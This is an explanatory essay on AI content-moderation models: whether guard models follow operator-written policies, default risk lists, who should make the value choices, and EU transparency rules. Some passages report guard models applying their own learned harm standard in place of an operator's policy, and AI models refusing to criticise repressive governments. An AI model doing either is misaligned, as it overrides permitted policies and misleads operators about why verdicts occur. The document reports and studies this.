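The changed policies should have altered more than 15 per cent of the verdicts on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but the models altered about 5 per cent on average. Leaving out the original policy hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the models had been relying on a learned idea of harm that resembled that policy.

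Most of the models could follow an unusual rule when the subject was harmless. Under a policy that forbade only ball sports, they classified texts about sport and other harmless topics with more than 95 per cent accuracy, though Llama Guard 4 and a guard model from NVIDIA did much worse. None of the multilingual prompts mentioned sport, so all of them should have passed under the same policy, but some models, including the Claude models, flagged more than 15 per cent of them.

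In another test, the researchers stopped mentioning safety and asked the models to sort prompts into "category 1" and "category 2". The models changed more than twice as many verdicts when given a different policy. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe texts) for the multilingual prompts. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Policy | "Safe" or "unsafe" | "1" or "2" |
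|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Self-harm allowed, any mention of sex forbidden | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Any mention of the five subjects forbidden | 54.1% | 55.9% |

The middle row is good evidence that the word "unsafe" leads the models to apply a learned standard. But the numbered version also gave the verdict for each subject separately, without severity as an intermediate step, and this clearer layout may explain part of the gain. However, when the models judged chatbots' replies along with the prompts, numbering lowered accuracy under the strictest policy from 68.4 to 49.4 per cent.

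The fall in accuracy also varied between datasets. On a public benchmark of chatbot replies, where the researchers had to change the policy in a different way, accuracy rose slightly under one changed version, from 78.2 to 80.2 per cent. Since the models were often wrong under the original policy, they had probably already flagged some texts that only the stricter version forbade, and those verdicts did not need to change. The study shows that models often fail to follow a changed policy, but comparing 5 per cent with 15 probably overstates the failure somewhat.

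Some of this resistance may be deliberate. A developer has good reason to build a guard model that still flags encouragement to suicide after someone edits the prompt. But someone who runs a support forum for survivors may have an equally good reason to write a rule that allows frank discussion of self-harm. If the model does not follow her rule, its verdict looks like any other, so she may believe that the rule produced it.

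### Intentions and instructions

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested language models on three separate rules, which prohibited strongly offensive wording, harmful intent, and text that itself contains usable instructions for doing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks the rule on intent but not the rule on instructions, because it contains none. Meta's Llama 3.1 classified it as unsafe under both rules.

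The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 the same texts under each rule. When the rules on intent and instructions required different verdicts, they counted how often a model got both right. The models did so in 22 to 53 per cent of cases on three datasets, but in only 6 to 17 per cent on the fourth, which consists of real conversations with a chatbot. Random guessing would get both right 25 per cent of the time. A model can score lower than that by giving the same verdict under both rules, since one of the two must then be wrong.

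To produce the correct answers, another language model, GPT-4.1, scored each text on six features, such as how offensive its wording was and how much practical detail it gave, and fixed formulas turned the scores into verdicts. Five people then judged 200 of the texts. Their majority verdict matched the formulas 84 per cent of the time on intent and 98 per cent on instructions, so mistaken labels are unlikely to explain most of the failures. However, on the chatbot conversations, the models also did badly when both rules required the same verdict, getting both right in only 24 to 59 per cent of cases, so difficulty telling the rules apart does not explain all of their errors on that dataset.

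This distinction matters to a newspaper that reports on crime. An editor might want to publish angry comments that reveal bad intentions but hold any that explain how to carry them out. These results suggest that the filter could hold both kinds even if she wrote that policy clearly.

### Models trained to follow new rules

Developers have tried to solve this problem in training. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, showed their model the same texts under different policies and recalculated the correct verdict each time. They then tested it on four groups of 500 examples. The table compares SingGuard, in its slower mode that checks every rule, with a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B:

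| Verdict under the default rules | Verdict under the supplied policy | Qwen3-VL-8B correct | SingGuard correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

SingGuard enforced new prohibitions much better than the general model, but it still let through 43 per cent of the content they covered. It was no better than the general model at allowing content that the supplied policy permitted, so this training would not have helped an operator who wanted a more lenient filter than the default.

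Training on a single policy can prevent a model from applying any other. Piao and colleagues trained an image model on a policy under which every picture was safe. The model then also classified every picture as safe under four stricter policies, so it missed every violation.

The Bluesky study compared guard models with general models from the same families. The table shows how each did on the random posts, of which the researchers judged 2.7 per cent to be unsafe:

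| Model | Policy supplied | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 11.5% | 9% | 42% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 (general) | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 7% | 96% | 0.13 |
| Mistral (general) | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 22% | 88% | 0.35 |

Llama Guard 4 performed better when given Bluesky's policy, so the text did affect its output, but the general model it derives from followed the policy better. Shieldstral, whose developers had trained it to accept different policies, flagged about a third of all posts. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that specialised safety models are poorly suited to moderating social media. That conclusion is fair for these two models, built mainly to check chatbot conversations, but the study did not include gpt-oss-safeguard.

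### Rules or precedents

An editor can also show a model her past decisions instead of a detailed policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave each model ten posts for every label that Bluesky's moderation system used, plus ten safe posts. Typical examples of each label worked best. With them, Gemini 3.5 did about as well as with the full written policy (an F1 of 0.59 versus 0.60).

Google's smaller Gemma 4 also had a similar F1 with either method (0.52 with the policy and 0.47 with examples), but made different mistakes. With examples instead of the policy, its recall rose from 67 to 92 per cent and its precision fell from 42 to 31 per cent. It became a stricter filter, although nobody had decided that missed violations mattered more. The selection of examples may have contributed, since violations far outnumbered safe posts.

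A model given past decisions as examples can also repeat the mistakes in them. The researchers thought that about 16 per cent of a sample of posts labelled by Bluesky's system did not break the rules. Examples are harder to challenge than a written policy, because a reader would have to see them and then work out what the model had inferred from them. Gemma 4 also processed posts about six and a half times more slowly with examples than with the full written policy.

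### One policy, two readings

Two models can apply the same written policy and disagree. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the full policy and asked each to quote the rules that supported its verdicts. The models usually chose the same label, but when they didn't, they tended to cite different rules. On some posts that Gemma 4 labeled rude and Qwen 3.5 labeled safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 cited the exceptions. Gemma 4 labeled a crude post about Christ "intolerance", citing the post's attack on Christian feeling, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it only "rude".

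Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each case where the models disagreed. The two researchers agreed only a little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.27. Many of the models' disagreements therefore resemble those between human labellers who share a guideline, and a better model would not necessarily remove them. An editor who switches from one model to the other may change how her newspaper treats rude comments even if its written policy stays the same.

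The rules that models cite help a policy writer find where the policy needs work. If the models keep disagreeing about whether an exception covers satire, she can decide and add the answer to the policy. But a citation does not prove that the rule caused the verdict, because a model can reach a verdict first and then produce a rule that fits it.

### Lists that come with the model

If an operator supplies no policy, the model applies its developer's. SingGuard's default list has eight "dimensions", divided into 27 categories and more than 80 specific risks. One dimension is benign content, and the other seven cover harms: sexual content, crime and public safety, unethical behaviour, cybersecurity and information manipulation, the safety of AI agents, politically sensitive content, and animal abuse.

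Each heading reflects a judgment about what deserves suspicion. A company might reasonably want to keep a shopping assistant away from politics, but a newspaper that treated "politically sensitive content" as a risk could end up holding back the comments it opened its comment section to receive. The newspaper can rewrite the list once somebody notices the problem, though a small site may have nobody responsible for checking.

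The developers of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a team at Alibaba, chose not to write their own list because it "could introduce its own biases and inconsistencies". They adopted one from S-Eval, an existing safety benchmark, with nine dimensions and 28 categories. An established list does have advantages. Outsiders can examine it, different models can use the same terms, and a developer cannot quietly shape it around its own product. But the people who wrote S-Eval's list also had to decide what was harmful:

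| Category | Part of its description | A choice it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Social disruption | Inciting "illegal assemblies" intended to severely disrupt public order | Whether to treat a peaceful protest without a permit as a danger |
| Extremist ideological trends | Advocating "the overthrow of established systems" | Whether opponents of a dictatorship count as extremists |
| Social ethics | Promoting cheating or "extreme selfishness" | How much selfishness is too much, and whether it is a safety matter at all |
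| Corruption of minors | Encouraging truancy | Whether to forbid a call for pupils to join a school strike |

Suppose a reader comments, "Let's all sit in the library on Saturday and refuse to leave until the council backs down." The first category might cover this, depending on local law and on how much disruption counts as severe. Someone who thinks civil disobedience has often improved societies will want a different rule from someone who puts public order first. Borrowing S-Eval's list avoids Alibaba's possible biases but adopts S-Eval's. If many developers borrow the same list, they will all repeat the same choices.

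Different companies' default lists may also resemble one another. Alloula and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others worked together on a standard set of 13 hazards for safety benchmarks. They suggest that this overlap explains why models did as well without the original policy as with it. A newspaper that tests a model only on an ordinary policy will therefore probably get good results whether or not the model uses the policy's text.

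### What the policy leaves out

A written policy can show which groups a rule protects, which exceptions it makes, and how severe a comment must be before the newspaper holds it. It shows much less about how the model will apply words such as "contempt", because that depends on the model's training data, whose labels already reflect other value judgments.

SingGuard's developers used several large language models to label unlabelled data and re-examine difficult cases, and kept only examples on which the models agreed. When YuFeng-XGuard's developers applied a single standard to data from many sources, the verdict on some texts changed between "safe" and "unsafe". They removed some of these texts to make the training data more coherent. Like the 2024 audit's requirement that annotators agree, both procedures can exclude disputed texts. A model trained on the remaining data has fewer examples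 of the hardest decisions, but it still classifies such texts when it receives them.

A policy also rarely specifies how certain the model should be before it flags something, so the model's training or a setting determines the balance between wrongful flags and misses. SingGuard has a mode that stops after a quick verdict if the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise checks the rules one by one. Whoever sets the confidence threshold decides which comments get the rule-by-rule check. The quick mode takes 0.43 seconds per example and follows changed policies 72 per cent of the time, compared with 7.28 seconds and 74 per cent for the slow mode. Most sites would probably accept the two-point loss to save time, but the policy their readers see would not mention this trade-off.

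An editor can test how much the wording of her policy affects the model's verdicts before she relies on the policy. She could take 200 comments, work out by hand which verdicts should change under a revised rule, and run the model with both versions of the rule. If 30 verdicts should change and only 10 do, the model is not applying the revised rule to at least 20 of the comments.

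## Who should make the value choices, and how they can be disclosed

An editor who tests her model in this way can tell readers which rule it applies, but readers may still ask why she gets to make the rule. They want to see the value judgments behind the classifier, and they want those judgments to be made by someone entitled to make them. A newspaper can meet one of these demands without meeting the other.

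After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove posts for violations such as graphic violence and hate speech. The public learned this from the Oversight Board, which Facebook launched in 2020 to review its moderation decisions. The Board said that the change reduced harmful content but made wrongful removals more likely, and that Meta had not reversed it by 11 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Oversight Board rules Facebook wrongfully removed 2 Israel-Hamas war posts*. The public can now see that Meta chose to risk more wrongful removals in order to leave up less harmful content, but Meta made that choice alone.

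Now suppose the newspaper picks 50 residents at random, and they vote to hold any comment that the software scores above 0.2 as a possible threat. The editor adopts this threshold but never publishes it. A reader whose comment is held cannot learn that residents chose the threshold, or check that the software uses it.

### Five candidates

A small *company*, such as a local newspaper, has a good claim to make the value choices itself. The editor answers for what she publishes, readers who dislike her rules can comment elsewhere, and a site for grieving parents can have different rules from a site for boxing fans. The claim weakens as a company grows. People whose relatives and customers all use Facebook can't easily leave it, and one company's choice may apply to a whole continent. *Trading nuance for scale?* found that large platforms applied 99 per cent of their moderation decisions uniformly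 across the European Economic Area.

A company may also keep a rule that it doubts. Meta used to remove every post that used "shaheed", an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr", for someone on its list of dangerous individuals. The word can also refer to the victim of an accident, and some Muslims use it as a first name. Meta told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The company began reconsidering the rule in 2020, could not agree internally on a new one, and asked the Board for advice only in 2023.

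Voters can replace a *legislature*, and in many countries courts can strike down its laws. These are strong reasons to let legislatures decide which speech is illegal. But an elected majority can use that power against an unpopular minority, and an authoritarian government can use it against its critics. Legislatures also change laws slowly, so they are poorly suited to detailed decisions such as whether a classifier should label "moron" as toxic.

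A global platform also has to choose which country's law to follow. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) explains that the company will not consider removing an organisation from its list while the United States designates it as a terrorist group. The list applied to a user in Beirut therefore depends partly on the decisions of a government she has no vote in electing or removing.

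*Affected communities* understand the phrases being judged and are harmed when a filter fails, but a rule often affects several communities in opposite ways. In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to end its blanket ban on "shaheed". The digital-rights group Access Now welcomed the advice in *A step in the right direction*, while CyberWell, a nonprofit that fights online antisemitism, criticised it in *Shaheed*. The old rule removed many harmless posts by Arabic speakers, while a looser one could expose Jewish users to more praise for people who murder Jews, so neither group can fairly decide for both. Members of a community also disagree with each other, as the annotators who judged reclaimed slurs did, so whoever picks a community's representatives may determine what they recommend.

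A *representative public panel*, drawn by lot, would include people who never join an advocacy group. Unlike the simulated jurors in jury learning, its members could hear evidence and change their minds. But a panel that represents a town would also have the same majority as the town. If a community makes up 5 per cent of the town, the chance that a panel of 12 includes none of its members is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. A panel of 100 would include five on average, and the other 95 could outvote them. The organisers could reserve seats for minorities or require a larger majority for rules that burden them, but they would also have to justify those safeguards.

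Value judgments are still controversial when experts make them instead of citizens. The Oversight Board consists of human rights experts. In a case about a German post on migration and sexual crime, it recommended that Meta stop giving unclear posts the benefit of the doubt. A critic at the libertarian Cato Institute objected that the Board had read the post in the most hostile way possible.

*Individual users* who set their own filters don't need to agree with each other, so one can hide all swearing while another reads everything. This may be the best solution for rudeness. But if a comment gives the councillor's address and urges readers to pay her a visit, she can hide it from herself but not from a neighbour who might act on it. Kayyali hopes for new platforms whose users help to write the policies, create the datasets and configure the software, but warns that decentralised platforms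 without meaningful moderation could fill with incitement. Personal filters also leave many choices to the supplier, since a slider marked "toxicity" lets the user set the threshold but not the definition.

Who should decide therefore depends on the choice. Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide on threats and incitement, which endanger people who never chose the filter, and users have the strongest claim to decide on swearing. For most of the content between these, such as contempt for a group, an editor can reasonably decide, provided she consults the people affected, gives her reasons, and lets readers appeal to someone she does not control. A company as large as Meta needs more outside control than an editor does, because its users have fewer alternatives.

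### What a newspaper could publish

Whoever decides, readers need enough detail to find the value judgments. The newspaper's disclosure for its threat filter might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry | What a reader could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A statement that a reasonable reader would take as an intention to harm someone | Whether veiled threats count |
| Guideline | Quoting a threat to condemn it is allowed; if the purpose is unclear, mark it as a threat | The treatment of doubtful cases |
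| Labeller pool | 40 paid residents, eight of them from the largest immigrant community, who saw the whole thread | Who is missing |
| Aggregation rule | Five labellers per comment; two votes are enough for "threat" | Why two votes and not three |
| Threshold and error costs | A moderator checks comments above 0.2, because a missed threat is four times as bad as a wrongful hold | The ratio of four to one |
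| Error rates by group | The filter wrongly holds 2% of permitted comments overall and 6% of those that mention immigrants; it misses 15% and 22% of threats | Why both rates are worse for comments about immigrants |

The editor already knows the first five items, so she can publish them with little effort. She should add the model's version and the date of her last calibration check.

Error rates by group require more work. The newspaper can sort comments by the groups they mention without knowing who wrote them, but to compare error rates by writers' ethnicity it would have to collect or guess personal data. Small samples also make these rates imprecise. If the filter wrongly holds four of 40 permitted comments from one group, the measured rate is 10 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 23 per cent.

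The editor also has to specify which error rate she means. Kayyali cites a leaked Facebook document stating that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This could mean that 77 percent of the deletions were mistakes, or that the algorithms deleted 77 percent of the non-violent Arabic posts they checked. The second would be far worse for Arabic speakers.

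### Ten requirements for a successor to Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a tool that could replace Perspective in research, five technical (T) and five about governance (G):

| Requirement | What it asks |
|---|---|
| T1 Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind every evaluation, and give each version a label that people can cite |
| T2 Validity | State what the tool measures and where that measure stops applying |
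| T3 Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| T4 Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| T5 Multilinguality | Test each language and report its results separately |
| G1 Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from vendors and from whatever it evaluates |
| G2 Transparency | Let outsiders audit the model, its training data and its annotation scheme |
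| G3 Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| G4 Accountability | Audit continuously, and publish the findings and the resulting changes |
| G5 Sustainability | Spread the funding so that one funder's exit cannot end the tool |

Perspective's history explains many of these. For example, researchers found that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A single overall figure would hide this gap. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both T1 and T2.

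Most items on the list would make choices visible or keep the tool running. Only G3 directly concerns who makes the choices, and it does not resolve the hardest part. Hartmann and colleagues hold that legitimacy does not require consensus, as long as the tool's makers document systematic disagreement and pass it on instead of averaging it away. That works for a researcher, who can report that two communities rate a comment differently, but not for a newspaper, which has to make a single decision.

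Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge two main obstacles. The first is privacy, because T3 and G2 would require more personal data about writers, targets and labellers, many of them from groups that exposure could harm most. A tool with data on a drag queen's sexuality might correctly classify her greeting as friendly, but somebody would then hold a record of her sexuality. When they released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts, they published identifiers and scores without the texts, which solves only a small part of this problem.

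The second obstacle is funding. Grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance, and Hartmann and colleagues know of no lasting way to pay for one, nor do they estimate the cost. They cite Meta's 2022 transfer of Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons as a precedent for changing a tool's owner. They concede that their list mainly reflects researchers' priorities and say that affected communities should check it.

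### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires companies to disclose some of this. Under Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, they must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, argue that literal accuracy is an unsuitable measure when violations are rare, and that the law does not specify which test data to use or which labels count as correct.

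Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly requires counts, which cannot show whether decisions were right. In late 2024, Meta's removals for nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals rose, but the figures cannot show by how much because many people never appeal. Davy traces the choice of metrics to a 2020 consultation in which the European Commission asked companies what they already published. The final list was very similar, so the companies had largely shaped the standard the public would judge them by.

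New templates have partly answered this criticism. They took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission (2025), and they ask for precision and recall as well as accuracy. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight large platforms. The figures allow a check that the companies may not have intended. Every error is either a miss or a wrongful flag, so if *p* is the share of test items that break the rules:

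1 − accuracy = *p* × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

Solving for *p* gives the last column:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test items that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
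| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100%, which is impossible |

If each company's figures describe a single test set, TikTok tested its software almost entirely on violations and YouTube almost entirely on permitted content, so their accuracy figures are not comparable. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same set, so it may have averaged them. By YouTube's figures, its software would catch about 16 of every 10,800 violations, and software that flagged nothing would be just as accurate. However, YouTube also reported a recall of 99.96 per cent for advertisements, so it may have counted violations in an unusual way.

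Companies also complied unevenly with the templates, which require results for each of the 24 official EU languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Companies must also send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database, but these records often don't match the reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database contained about 170,000.

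A company could report all of these metrics and still leave most of the newspaper's table empty. Precision and recall do not show who labelled the test items, what guideline they followed, how the company combined their answers, or how it weighed false positives against false negatives when it set the threshold. Results by language would not show whether a platform wrongly removes more English posts about gay people than about straight people.

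### What the Oversight Board has asked for

In its "shaheed" opinion, the Board asked Meta to explain how it sets thresholds and to publish a comparison of how well its classifiers perform in different languages or regions. Meta declined to publish the comparison, citing unspecified "limitations", and responded about thresholds by pointing to general pages on its website. The digital-rights group SMEX complained that the thresholds remained unclear and that Meta still withheld its lists of dangerous organisations and banned terms.

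The Board had more success with the definition. It recommended removing such uses of "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta had proposed six signals, but it accepted the Board's shorter list after testing it on real posts.

In March 2026 Meta announced plans to moderate with more advanced AI models. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users. They also worried that language models would decide which speech stays up without necessarily having human rights at their core, and asked Meta to run regular audits and publish its test results. A Board study that July gave this worry some support, finding that leading AI models refused more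 often when asked to criticise repressive governments (Constantin, 2026, *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*).

On 1 October, the Oversight Board announced research to produce industry-wide guidance in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked for comments on six topics, including how language models compare with existing systems, when a person should review a case, how to audit the models, and what to tell users who appeal. None of the six covers who should write the policy that the models apply. In its reply, CyberWell (2026) stressed coded language, such as the use of a juice-box emoji to mean Jews because "juice" sounds similar. The Board will also draw on confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may learn things it cannot publish.

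### Evasion and political pressure

Companies can object that disclosure helps people evade filters, and for some details this is true. Someone who can see a comment's score while typing can reword a threat until the score falls from 0.21 to 0.19. But people also evade filters that nobody has explained to them. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* mentions the code words "unalive" for death, "dinner parties" for anti-vaccine groups and "accountants" for sex workers.

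Live scores and lists of suspicious words help evaders most, while critics mainly need the definition, the labeller pool, the error costs and the error rates. Knowing that most labellers were under 40, for example, doesn't help anyone disguise a threat. A company could therefore publish what critics need and show the rest only to independent auditors. It should still publish any banned words that many people use innocently, such as "shaheed", because those people cannot avoid or contest a ban they don't know about. Publicity can also lead companies to close loopholes, as when Facebook began to treat age as a protected characteristic after ProPublica's article.

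The objection about political pressure is harder to answer. If a platform published a lower threshold for attacks on one religion than for attacks on another, politicians would campaign against it. But secrecy does not prevent political pressure, as Facebook's internal warning about "conservative partners" shows, and it favors people who already have access to the company.

But under a government that jails its critics, officials who see a published threshold know which number to demand that a company change. A platform there may do better to show its thresholds to auditors abroad instead. In a democracy, a newspaper can limit pressure from officials by changing its policy only on fixed dates and publishing who asked for each change. A councillor who asks the editor to ban the word "moron" would then know that readers will learn of the request.
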